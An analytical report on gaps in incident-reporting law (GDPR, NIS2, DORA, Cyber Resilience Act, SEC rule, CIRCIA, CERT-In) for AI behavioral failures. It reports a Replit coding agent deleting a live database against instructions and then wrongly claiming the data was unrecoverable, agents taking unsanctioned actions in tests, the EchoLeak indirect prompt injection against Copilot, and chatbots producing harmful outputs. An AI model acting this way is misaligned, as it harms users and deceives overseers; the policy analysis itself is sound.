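# AI behavioral failures that cybersecurity and privacy reporting laws do not catch

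## What a reporting duty consists of, and what counts as a behavioral failure

Incident reporting laws require organizations to notify a public authority, and sometimes the people affected, when a defined type of incident occurs. For computer systems, that is nearly always a security failure. If an intruder copies a shop's customer file, EU law generally requires the shop to notify a data protection authority. US law may require it to notify the customers and, if its shares are publicly traded there, to disclose the theft to investors. If the same shop's chatbot encourages a user to harm himself, none of those duties applies, because nobody broke in, no records leaked and the chatbot kept running. Newer AI laws in the EU and a few US states cover some harms like this one, under their own conditions.

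### The parts of a reporting duty

Every reporting duty has five parts. The duty-holder is the organization that must report. The addressee is whoever receives the report, usually a regulator but sometimes the public or the people harmed. The trigger is the legal test for whether an event must be reported. The deadline sets how long the duty-holder has to report and when that period starts. The consequence is what happens to a duty-holder that does not report.

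The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has all five. Under Article 33, the duty-holder is the "controller", the organization that decides why and how to process personal data. The addressee is the national supervisory authority. The trigger is a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The controller must report within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, if feasible, and give reasons for any delay beyond that. A company that only handles data on the controller's behalf, such as a payroll firm, reports to the controller instead. The controller must also keep a record of its breaches so that the authority can check whether it complied. The consequence of failing to notify is a possible fine of up to 10 million euros or 2 percent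 of the controller's worldwide annual turnover, according to Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a lawyer's guide to the notification rules. The authority can also penalize poor data security as a separate infringement.

A reporting duty does not work if any of the five is missing. Without a duty-holder, each organization involved can assume that another will report. This is a current problem for AI because the signs of a failure are spread among cloud providers, partner companies and firms that build products on a model, and no single organization can see them all (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

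If a reporting duty names no recipient, reports stay in the company's own files. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found this weakness in US government documents on AI, which recommended reporting mechanisms but not necessarily ones that sent reports outside the organization. The paper was written before any state had passed a frontier AI law.

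A reporting duty needs a deadline because one reason to collect security reports is to warn the next target before it is attacked. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) quotes Chris Butera of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describing such warnings as a purpose of the agency's reporting system. Finally, a duty with no consequence for ignoring it is voluntary in practice, and voluntary reporting leaves gaps. CSET found that in healthcare, which had relied on voluntary reporting, incidents were missing and analysts could not compare the data.

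The lack of a suitable trigger is hard to notice. A law can name a duty-holder, a regulator, a 72-hour limit and a heavy fine and still produce no report when a chatbot injures someone, because the event never met the test. The company has broken no rule by staying silent, so the regulator has no overdue report to look for. Sidhu and colleagues argue that the trigger's definition affects monitoring, classification and investigation as well as reporting. CISA's questionnaire, which the agency revised in November 2026, is an example. According to Mascellino, it covers whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. All four categories presuppose an attacker or at least a person at fault, so none fits well when an AI system causes harm without an attack.

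### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security law protects three properties of data and systems, known as the security triad. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the information. A clinic loses confidentiality when it sends one patient's test results to another. Integrity means nobody has improperly altered or destroyed the information. A company loses integrity when a fraudster changes a supplier's bank details in its records and the next payment goes to him. Availability means people entitled to use the information or system can do so when they need to. A hospital loses availability when ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, shuts its staff out of the appointments system.

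A security incident does not require an attacker, since a misaddressed envelope or a flooded server room can cause one. But confidentiality, integrity and availability describe the condition of the information or the machine, not whether the machine uses the information well. A chatbot can keep its users' conversations secret, run on unaltered code and respond within a second at any hour, and still give an answer that leads to someone's death.

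Mandatory reporting developed around the triad largely because victims could not discover data theft for themselves. California passed the first general breach notification law in 2002, and from July 2003 it required businesses to tell residents when someone had acquired their unencrypted personal information without authorization. The reasoning was that customers who know about a theft can watch their bank accounts, but a company that has lost their data would rather not tell them. Other states copied the law, and by 2018 all fifty had one.

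The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, widened the reporting duty to cover the loss, destruction and alteration of personal data as well as their disclosure, and made a regulator the main recipient of reports. Thomas Helbing explains that an organization must notify the authority when a breach poses a risk to people, and must also notify those people when the risk is high.

The next laws focused more on services than on personal data. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 covers organizations that society depends on, such as power companies, hospitals and railways. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has covered finance since January 2025. Both laws give more weight to availability, because an outage at a grid operator or a payments firm can matter more than a leak. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act then extended reporting duties to makers of hardware and software products, starting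 on 11 September 2026.

The U.S. government long relied on infrastructure companies to report cyberattacks voluntarily. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software to get into federal agencies. In 2021, a ransomware attack led the Colonial Pipeline company to shut down a main fuel pipeline serving the East Coast. Concern after attacks like these prompted the move to mandatory reporting, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022.

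There were practical reasons to keep the same test as the laws spread. Security teams already watched for these events, and an engineer can often confirm within hours that a file has gone or a server is down. The organization that reports is also usually a victim of the event. These reasons apply less well to the chatbot. Deciding whether its replies pushed a user toward suicide requires a judgment about causes and about a particular person, and much of the evidence may be in a private conversation. The organization that would have to report is also the one whose product did the harm. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring this kind of report, since manufacturers must report on their own products, but those reports still concern security.

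Governments that turned to AI later often reused existing rules and institutions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examines twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer, meaning no company that trains AI models above the computing threshold in California's law. Reporting duties in these jurisdictions use channels borrowed from other regimes, and four in five of the governing bodies have mandates older than general-purpose AI. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. The dataset for this working paper is still being revised and does not cover the United States, but the figures suggest that an old reporting trigger can easily stay in force after the problem it was written for has passed.

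### The main security-based regimes

A security-based regime is a reporting law triggered by a compromise of the security triad. The table lists six, but there are others. For example, Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* mentions that cleared US defense contractors must report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours.

| Regime | Duty-holder | Addressee | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
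| GDPR (EU) | The controller of the personal data | National data protection authority; also the affected people if the risk to them is high | 72 hours from awareness, where feasible, for the authority; "without undue delay" for the people |
| NIS2 (EU) | "Essential" and "important" entities in sectors such as energy, health and transport | National incident response team or other competent authority | Early warning 24 hours and fuller notification 72 hours from awareness; final report a month after the notification |
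| DORA (EU) | Banks, insurers and most other financial firms | The firm's financial supervisor | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours from awareness; later reports follow |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | National incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Early warning 24 hours and fuller notification 72 hours from awareness; final report follows |
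| SEC rule (US) | Publicly traded companies | Securities and Exchange Commission, in a filing that investors can read | Four business days after the company determines that the incident is material |
| CIRCIA (US, not yet in effect) | Covered entities in 16 critical infrastructure sectors | CISA | 72 hours from reasonable belief that an incident occurred; 24 hours after a ransom payment |

The event that starts a reporting deadline matters more than the deadline's length. Under the GDPR, the time runs from when the organization becomes aware of the breach. Under the SEC rule, the four days start when the company concludes that the incident would matter to investors. This gives the company some say over the timing, although the rule forbids unreasonable delay in reaching that conclusion. DORA combines the two approaches, with a short deadline after the organization classifies the incident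 and an outer limit that runs from awareness.

CIRCIA's new duties do not yet bind anyone. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024, missed a statutory deadline in October 2025 and missed its own target of September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and the final provisions and effective date are not yet known. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) puts the likely start in early 2027. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else.

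The scope could also still change. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 entities, a figure that Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) repeats, and many commenters asked the agency to narrow it. The consequences of not reporting are milder than under the GDPR. CIRCIA lets CISA demand information, issue a subpoena if the company does not answer, and refer a company that defies the subpoena to the Attorney General, who can go to court.

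The GDPR row may change too. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed a position that would give controllers 96 hours to report breaches and require them to report only those likely to cause a high risk, as Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describes. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the 72-hour deadline stands for now.

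### What counts as a behavioral failure

A behavioral failure is a harmful or unauthorized result of what an AI system says, does, or proves able to do, whether or not anyone broke into a computer system. It comes in four kinds.

Harmful outputs are words, images or decisions whose content does damage, such as a health chatbot's advice to take ten times the safe dose of a drug. Manipulation means steering a person's beliefs or choices by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. For example, a companion app might tell a lonely teenager that his family does not care about him so that he keeps talking to it.

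Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the authority its developer or operator gave it, in a way they did not intend or could not promptly stop. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions, might delete a database's backups when it was only asked to tidy the database. Statutes use the phrase more narrowly. California's law, for example, counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Dangerous capability discovery is a finding, usually from testing, that a model can do something that could cause severe harm, before any harm occurs. For example, a developer's evaluation might show that its model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. "Failure" is a slightly awkward word for such a finding, since the test may have worked as planned, but the authorities have as much reason to want the information.

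Loss of control has already occurred. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two frontier developers each published accounts of agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. A law that applies only once a product reaches customers would not cover these events, because they all happened in testing.

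The four kinds overlap. A chatbot that talks a user into self-harm may have both produced a harmful output and manipulated the user. The distinction is still useful because each kind requires different evidence. A single message can be enough to establish a harmful output, while manipulation may become apparent only over weeks of conversation. To establish a loss of control, an investigator has to compare a log of the agent's actions with the permissions it had. The only evidence of a dangerous capability may be the developer's test results.

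Some failures that involve AI are ordinary security incidents, not behavioral failures. Examples are a thief copying a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or a fault taking a chatbot offline. Other events are both. When an AI agent breaks into another company's server, that company has suffered a security incident and may have to report it. For the agent's developer, the same event is a behavioral failure, which a security-based regime often does not require it to report.

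Behavioral failure also differs from "AI incident", a more common term with no settled meaning. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions in use. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, including violations of intellectual property rights. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes alleged harms and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. A company that trains a model on pirated books might therefore have an AI incident under the OECD's definition without any behavioral failure, because the wrong lies in the company's conduct rather than the model's behavior. A dangerous capability that a developer finds in testing is a behavioral failure but not an OECD incident.

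Any count depends on the definition used. Schwab and colleagues cite 362 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, and treat such figures as an incomplete sign of a rising pattern. Sidhu and colleagues ask when a single incident begins and ends, even under an agreed definition, and how to count harm that one model causes across many people. If a chatbot leaves thousands of users a little more dependent on it each month, the failure has no start date from which a reporting law could measure a 72-hour limit.

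## How security-based triggers read an AI failure

An organization deciding whether it must report an event has to start with the law's definitions, which are often only a sentence or two long. GDPR, NIS2, DORA, the Cyber Resilience Act, the SEC's disclosure rule and the rules of CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, each have their own. CIRCIA will add another set once CISA publishes the final rule.

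### The wording of the triggers

The GDPR requires organizations to report only a "personal data breach", which Article 4(12) defines as "a breach of security leading to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration" or unauthorized disclosure of personal data, or unauthorized access to it. *What is a personal data breach?*, from the Polish data protection authority (UODO), explains that the event must concern personal data, lead to one of the listed results, and be caused by a violation of data security rules. The EDPB's *Personal data breaches* likewise describes a breach as "a security incident" with those results. Unlawful use of personal data without a security incident is therefore not a breach, as Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Article 4(12) GDPR)* explains. For example, a company that feeds customer records into an AI system without a legal basis violates the GDPR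 but has no breach to report.

Under the European Union's NIS2, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), an incident can be reportable without a breach of security. Article 6(6) defines an incident as "an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data, or of the services that a network or information system offers. Authenticity, which the directive adds to the usual three properties, means that data come from their apparent source. Entities must report "significant" incidents, which Article 23(3) defines as those that have caused or could cause "severe operational disruption of the services or financial loss" for the entity, or "considerable material or non-material damage" to others.

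The European Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 (2024) specifies more exactly when an incident is significant for some digital businesses, including cloud providers, online marketplaces and social networks. One criterion is that the incident has caused or could cause a person's death. This criterion applies only if the event is an incident. If a marketplace's chatbot recommends a lethal mixture of cleaning products and a customer dies, the harm is serious enough, but the marketplace has no incident to report because its data and services were intact.

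DORA, the European Union's regulation for finance, defines two kinds of incident. An ICT-related incident (ICT is information and communication technology) is an unplanned event that "compromises the security of the network and information systems" and harms data or the firm's services. A payment-related incident is an unplanned event, "whether ICT-related or not", that has an adverse impact on payment data or on "the payment-related services provided by the financial entity", and it does not have to involve a compromise of security. Firms must report incidents of either kind only if they are major. A separate regulation sets the classification criteria, which include the number of clients affected, the duration and the economic loss, according to *Digital operational resilience Act (DORA)*, a guide from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank.

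The Cyber Resilience Act has two reporting triggers, actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to attack a system. It is actively exploited when a malicious actor is already using it, according to the guide *Actively exploited vulnerability*. Article 14(1) requires a manufacturer to report "any actively exploited vulnerability contained in the product with digital elements" once it learns of it (Springlex, *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, 2024). An incident is severe if it could weaken the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or could introduce malicious code.

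Listed companies use the SEC's Form 8-K to announce important events between their regular reports. Item 1.05 of the form requires a company to file when it "experiences a cybersecurity incident" that it judges to be material. The SEC defines such an incident as "an unauthorized occurrence" on or through the company's information systems that jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. When it adopted the rule in 2023, the SEC said that an accident counts as unauthorized.

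*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) quotes two definitions from the CERT-In rules of 2013. A "cyber security incident" is an adverse event that violates an explicit or implied security policy, "resulting in unauthorized access, denial of service or disruption", unauthorized use of a computer or unauthorized changes to data. A "cyber incident" is broader and includes an event that "threatens public safety, undermines public confidence" or harms the national economy. The grammar is loose enough that this definition could be read to cover an AI failure that does any of these things without affecting security. But the reporting duty applies to an annexed list of security events, such as probing of critical networks and unauthorized access. CERT-In lengthened the list in April 2022 and set a six-hour reporting deadline. The list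 now mentions AI systems, but as targets of attacks and suspicious activity.

### Four questions

These definitions have enough in common to reduce to four questions. An organization can take them in order and stop at the first "no".

1. Did the event compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or a service?
2. Did a breach of security, or an act without authority, bring it about?
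3. Did it affect the duty-holder's own system, data or product?
4. Was it serious enough?

The regimes differ mainly on the last three.

| Regime | Breach of security or lack of authority | Whose system or data | How serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Required, though an accident can be a breach | Personal data for which the controller is responsible | Any risk to people's rights and freedoms that is not unlikely |
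| NIS2 | Not required | The entity's own data and services | Severe disruption or loss, or considerable damage to others, actual or possible |
| DORA, ICT-related | The event must compromise security, with or without an attacker | The financial firm's systems | High adverse impact on systems behind critical functions |
| DORA, payment-related | Not required | The firm's payment data and services | High adverse impact on payment services |
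| Cyber Resilience Act | A malicious actor for a vulnerability; an effect on product security for an incident | The manufacturer's product | Any active exploitation; only severe incidents |
| SEC rule | Required, but accidents count | Systems the company owns or uses | Material to investors |
| CERT-In rules | Violation of a security policy | The definition sets no limit | The event is of a type on the list |

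Neither NIS2 nor DORA's payment-related trigger requires a breach of security. This matters for AI because an agent can do damage with valid credentials and no attacker, and under NIS2 the entity does not have to decide whether that was a security breach. DORA's ICT-related trigger does require compromised security, but it is almost as easy to meet when data disappear or a system goes down. It takes its meaning of "security" from NIS2, where the word means a system's ability to resist events that could compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a system that went down evidently did not resist. The requirement does exclude an event that makes a service worse but leaves security intact.

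### A bank chatbot gives wrong advice

Suppose a man who has lost his job asks his bank's chatbot whether he can pause his loan payments. The bank has a hardship scheme he qualifies for, but the chatbot replies that no such scheme exists. He misses three payments, the bank charges him fees and records a default, and a landlord then turns him down because of his credit record.

The event did not compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. No outsider saw the man's data, the bank's records are accurate (he did miss the payments), and the chatbot was online throughout. The bank therefore has nothing to report under the GDPR, the SEC rule or the CERT-In rules. This would be true even if the chatbot had given 20,000 customers the same answer, because the number of victims matters only once there is a compromise.

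DORA comes closest to covering this case, because wrong advice arguably has an adverse impact on a service the bank provides. But an ICT-related incident must also compromise the security of the bank's systems, and the wrong advice did not. The payment-related definition has no such condition, so the bank would have to consider whether a hardship scheme is a payment-related service. It probably is not, since lending is different from moving money, and the payment system would have worked if the man had used it. A chatbot that told thousands of customers to send their transfers to the wrong account would be harder to classify.

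The answer could also change if the chatbot were able to edit records. If it wrote in the man's file that he had refused help, the bank would have to ask whether this was an accidental alteration of personal data.

### An agent deletes a database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He said he had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. The agent nevertheless deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin recovered the records, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized.

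Deletion destroys data and makes it unavailable, so the event compromised the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. It is less obvious that the event was a breach of security, since nobody broke in and the agent's credentials were valid. But the GDPR definition includes accidental destruction, and Thomas Helbing treats unintended negligence the same as a targeted attack. The SEC treats accidents as unauthorized, and under NIS2 it makes no difference whether the event was accidental.

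The remaining test is seriousness. Lemkin's project was small and the data was recovered, so he probably had nothing to report. If an agent deleted a hospital's appointment records, NIS2 would require an early warning. The hospital might still have to report after restoring a backup, because NIS2 also covers an incident that "is capable of causing" severe disruption. A quick recovery is more likely to remove the duty to report under the GDPR, since it may leave patients at little risk.

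The organization that lost the data must report it. Under the GDPR, the agent's supplier would at most have to inform its customer. The Cyber Resilience Act could now apply to the supplier if the agent counts as a product rather than a purely online service, which the act mostly leaves to NIS2. A manufacturer could then have to decide whether its agent's own mistake is an incident affecting "the security of the product".

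### A hidden instruction makes an assistant leak email

In June 2025 researchers at Aim Security described EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a worker's email and documents. The attacker sends the worker an email with instructions hidden in ordinary-looking text. When the worker later asks the assistant a question, the assistant may retrieve that email along with other material, follow the hidden instructions and send private content to the attacker's server. The worker does not have to click on anything. Security researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the researchers published it and found no sign that it had affected customers.

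Suppose that criminals had found the flaw first. Disclosing the mailbox's contents to them would be unauthorized, and therefore a breach of security, even though the assistant had permission to read the mailbox. The emails belong to the company using the assistant, so that company would have to report the breach under the GDPR unless the messages were harmless. Messages about staff illnesses or salaries would easily be serious enough. The assistant's maker might also have to report under the Cyber Resilience Act, since a malicious actor was exploiting a flaw in its product.

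The actual flaw would probably not meet these triggers because it had no known victim. Microsoft had a vulnerability, but nobody was actively exploiting it, and its customers had lost nothing.

### A network model gives one group worse service

A phone company uses a model to divide network capacity among its customers. Customers in one district rarely complain, and the model gives them slower connections every evening.

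Availability is the only property at stake. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024), a paper on reporting attacks against AI systems, uses the definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), under which a system is available if an authorized user can access and use it on demand. A slow connection meets that definition until it is so slow that a video call or an emergency call fails.

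Some regulators do count slowness. Under the Commission's 2024 implementing regulation, a cloud provider has a significant incident if availability is limited for more than an hour for over 5 percent of its EU users or over a million of them, whichever is fewer. Availability can count as limited when a service responds much more slowly than its average. So a cloud provider might have to report a slowdown that a phone company would not, because the regulation's list of businesses does not include phone companies. Even a cloud provider could miss a slowdown that had always been there. If the model favored other districts from its first day, slow service is a standing condition in this one, and an engineer comparing this week with last week would see no change, even though the harm is continuing and affects many people.

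Agarwal and Nene studied how Indian law treats this type of failure. They chose India partly because it has over a billion telephone subscribers and, like most countries, no general AI law. They listed ways AI could fail in a telephone network and sorted them by whether they were also cybersecurity incidents or data protection violations. Five were cybersecurity incidents, such as an attacker deceiving an AI system that detects intruders. Five were data protection violations, such as a chatbot revealing private information. Twelve were neither, including unfair division of bandwidth and speech recognition errors in customer service.

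They then compared the last group with the reporting triggers in three sets of laws:

- The Information Technology Act and the CERT-In rules. A total outage would be reportable as a loss of availability. A biased model that gave one group "consistently degraded, but still functional, service" would not be, and neither would a model whose performance declined gradually.
- The Telecommunications Act of 2023 and its rules of 2024. Operators must report a "security incident" within six hours, but the rules define this as an event with a real or potential risk to telecom cybersecurity.
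- The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. The trigger is a breach of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of personal data, which slow service does not involve.

The study analyzes legal texts, and its examples are plausible but mostly hypothetical, partly because operators are reluctant to disclose such failures. It therefore cannot show how often they happen. A few of the twelve examples look reportable. Agarwal and Nene include a model that schedules network reboots at peak hours and one that causes "service denial" in parts of the network, and both could count as a disruption under the CERT-In rules. The conclusion about bias and gradual decline is stronger, since none of the three triggers fits a service that is worse but still working.

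### Whether the report mentions AI

Even when an AI failure is reportable, the regulator may not learn that an AI system caused it. Under Article 23(4) of NIS2, the early warning must indicate whether the entity suspects "unlawful or malicious acts" and whether the incident could have effects across borders. The final report gives the type of threat or root cause. An entity could name an AI agent there, but the directive doesn't require that much detail. Member states could ask for it on their own forms. A GDPR notification covers the nature of the breach, the people and records affected, the likely consequences and the remedies, but Article 33 doesn't list the cause as a separate item. A company filing with the SEC describes the material aspects of the incident's "nature, scope, and timing" and decides for itself whether the AI agent's involvement is material.

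DORA's form, in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302, is more detailed, and its main headings for the cause are malicious actions, process failure, system failure, human error and external events. A bank whose agent deleted a database could reasonably choose system failure because the software misbehaved, process failure because nobody limited the agent's permissions, or human error because an employee gave it the credentials. Two banks with the same problem could choose different causes, and a supervisor counting the forms by cause would not see that agents were involved in either case.

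The email leak has a similar problem. On CISA's questionnaire, it might fit best under social engineering, although the attacker deceived a program rather than a person.

A more careful form would not solve all of this, because the organization may not know the cause. Bieringer and colleagues point out that a flaw in an AI system may come from poor training data, code or another company's model, and that it may be impossible to prove which.

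### Is a harmful output a loss of integrity?

The bank in the first case has nothing to report because wrong advice does not count as a compromise of the triad. If it counted as a loss of integrity, existing laws would cover many more behavioral failures.

One can reasonably argue that a model's wrong output is an integrity failure even when nobody has altered the system. Researchers who study attacks on machine learning have long applied the word "integrity" to a model's outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the attacker's aim, and one such aim is to violate integrity by making a model give wrong results. In an evasion attack, for example, someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that a car's vision system identifies it as a speed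 limit sign. This is an integrity attack even though the attacker does not touch the car's software or the model's weights, and the camera takes an accurate picture of the sign. Bieringer and colleagues classify evasion the same way. Since GDPR and NIS2 also cover accidents, on this argument it should not matter whether the wrong result came from an attacker or from the model's own weakness.

Two pieces of wording support treating a chatbot's false answer as a loss of integrity. Bieringer and colleagues use the ISO definition of integrity as accuracy and completeness, and a chatbot that denies that a real hardship scheme exists is inaccurate. NIS2 protects the integrity of services as well as data. Banks follow DORA instead, but an electricity supplier could fall under NIS2. If its chatbot wrongly told customers with medical equipment at home that they could not register for protection from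 disconnection, someone could argue that the chatbot service had lost its integrity and that the damage was considerable.

A model that behaves as its developer trained it to behave has not been altered. Its weights are the ones the company approved, the customer's question arrived as he typed it, and he received the answer exactly as the model produced it. In an evasion attack, by contrast, someone tampers with the input. The NIST taxonomy classifies attackers' aims, so it offers little guidance on a failure that has no attacker. US federal information security law defines integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", which also presupposes a change. Accuracy in the ISO sense concerns whether information is preserved faithfully, so an archive that keeps a newspaper's mistaken report word for word has preserved the report's integrity.

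The broad reading would also be hard to limit. Software often gives wrong answers, such as a bad driving route or a mistaken weather forecast, and each one would become a possible security incident. NIS2 defines an incident as an event "compromising" integrity, which suggests that the service had integrity beforehand. On that interpretation, a language model that has always given some wrong answers does not lose integrity when it gives another.

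The reply is the better reading for ordinary bad advice, and even more so for manipulation, since a companion app that keeps a lonely user talking may be doing exactly what its maker wanted. It is weaker when the system has changed. If a company installs a faulty update and its chatbot starts giving dangerous answers overnight, the chatbot's behavior can be compared before and after the update, and the text of NIS2 does not clearly exclude calling the change a loss of integrity in the service.

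Even a clear loss of integrity may not lead to a report. *A new day has dawned* (Gold, 2026), a lawyer's analysis for Reuters, gives the example of an attacker who poisons a credit-scoring model by tampering with its training data, so that it gives inaccurate scores to one demographic group. The people it scores are harmed, but no one has "acquired" a record, which US state notification laws generally require. Gold argues that the GDPR does not fit either, which is more debatable because alteration of personal data is enough there. But the attacker altered the model and its training data, and the applicants' own records may be untouched. Gold leaves open whether corrupting a model that processes personal data is a breach "involving" those data. Accepting the integrity argument would therefore mostly extend NIS2, because the GDPR would still require altered personal data and state laws would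 still require someone to have acquired records.

### Software vulnerability disclosure

Security also has a system, separate from the incident laws, for reporting software flaws before or after someone exploits them. Its main catalog, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each publicly known flaw a number. A related list, Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), covers general types of flaw. Submitting a flaw to CVE is voluntary. Normally the finder tells the software's maker privately, and the details become public after an agreed period for fixing the flaw.

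Bieringer and colleagues argue that adapting this system to attacks on AI is "doomed to fail". A CVE entry usually describes a defect in a specific piece of software, but the main weaknesses of AI models are general. An evasion attack may work on almost any model that accepts inputs, so a catalog entry for each model would give readers little information. Attackers can also vary their inputs endlessly, so one weakness can produce very many incidents. Because many of these weaknesses have no reliable fix, the private waiting period has no clear purpose. Other companies often cannot check a report because the model and its data are confidential. How much an error matters also depends on the product. A vision system that confuses red and green is dangerous in a self-driving car but much less so at a supermarket checkout, where it might mix up red and green apples.

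The CVE system can handle some AI flaws, so "doomed" is too strong. EchoLeak received a CVE number, and Microsoft fixed it. The researchers had found a specific path through a specific product that its maker could close, and the system handles such flaws well. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that CVE can cover flaws in the software on which models run, and cite an entry for TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library. Their objections apply better to the underlying weakness, which is that language models cannot reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only read. Microsoft closed one path, but other assistants that read outside email may have the same weakness.

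Vulnerability reporting suits attacks better than behavioral failures that need no attacker, because a flaw counts as a vulnerability only if someone could exploit or trigger it to compromise security. The Cyber Resilience Act makes some of this voluntary reporting mandatory, but only when a malicious actor is already exploiting the flaw. A manufacturer that learns its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to honest users has no exploited vulnerability to report.

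## Harmful outputs and manipulation of users

A chatbot can encourage a suicidal teenager, accuse an innocent man of murder or turn a stranger's photograph into a sexual image. Security-based reporting rules cover such an event only if data or a service was also compromised. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 differ in who knew about the harm and how quickly others found out. These differences matter because a reporting duty is most useful when nobody outside the company can see what happened.

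### A teenager's conversations with ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. His parents found the conversations on his phone after his death and sued OpenAI in August. Their complaint alleges that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family. It also alleges that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot urged him many times to seek help.

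If the complaint is right, OpenAI had warning signs while Raine was alive. His parents saw them only after his death, and the public learned of them from the lawsuit. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Regulators and the makers of other chatbots could have used that information earlier, but no security-based reporting regime required OpenAI to share it.

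The four-question test stops at the first question because the conversations stayed private, nobody altered them, and ChatGPT was available throughout. Confidentiality made the harm harder to discover, since only Raine and OpenAI's systems had access to the messages.

Conversations can also contain warnings of violence against other people. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of reporting criteria against ten AI incidents. In one, OpenAI's internal systems flagged a user's violent conversations, the company allegedly did not alert the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. The criteria excluded this case because ChatGPT might have helped detect the attacker but had no established part in causing the attack. That seems right for a law about AI failures, because warning the police about a dangerous user is a separate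 duty from reporting a dangerous chatbot to a regulator. Both duties would arise if a chatbot encouraged a user to carry out an attack.

### A false murder conviction

In 2024 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, made the case public by filing a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority.

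OpenAI could not have reported this event when it happened because the company did not know about it. Its systems process a false statement about a private person like any other sentence. Holmen discovered the answer only because he asked about himself. A neighbor or employer who asked the same question might have believed the answer and never told him. A 72-hour reporting limit that starts when the company becomes aware of an event would have started, at the earliest, when someone complained.

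The first of the four questions is harder here than in the case of the bank chatbot, because the false answer is itself personal data. But Article 5 of the GDPR lists accuracy separately from "integrity and confidentiality", its security principle. The noyb complaint relied on accuracy, while a personal data breach is a failure of security. ChatGPT also made up a new record of Holmen's life rather than altering an accurate one. Holmen could therefore complain and ask for a correction, but OpenAI had no breach to report.

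### Sexualized images on X

In late December 2025, users of X began replying to other people's photographs with requests that Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, undress the people in them. Grok often complied and posted the results in public. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) sampled 20,000 images that Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January. One of Google's Gemini models classified 53 percent as showing people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini, and 2 percent as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud examined the second group by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, some of them very young.

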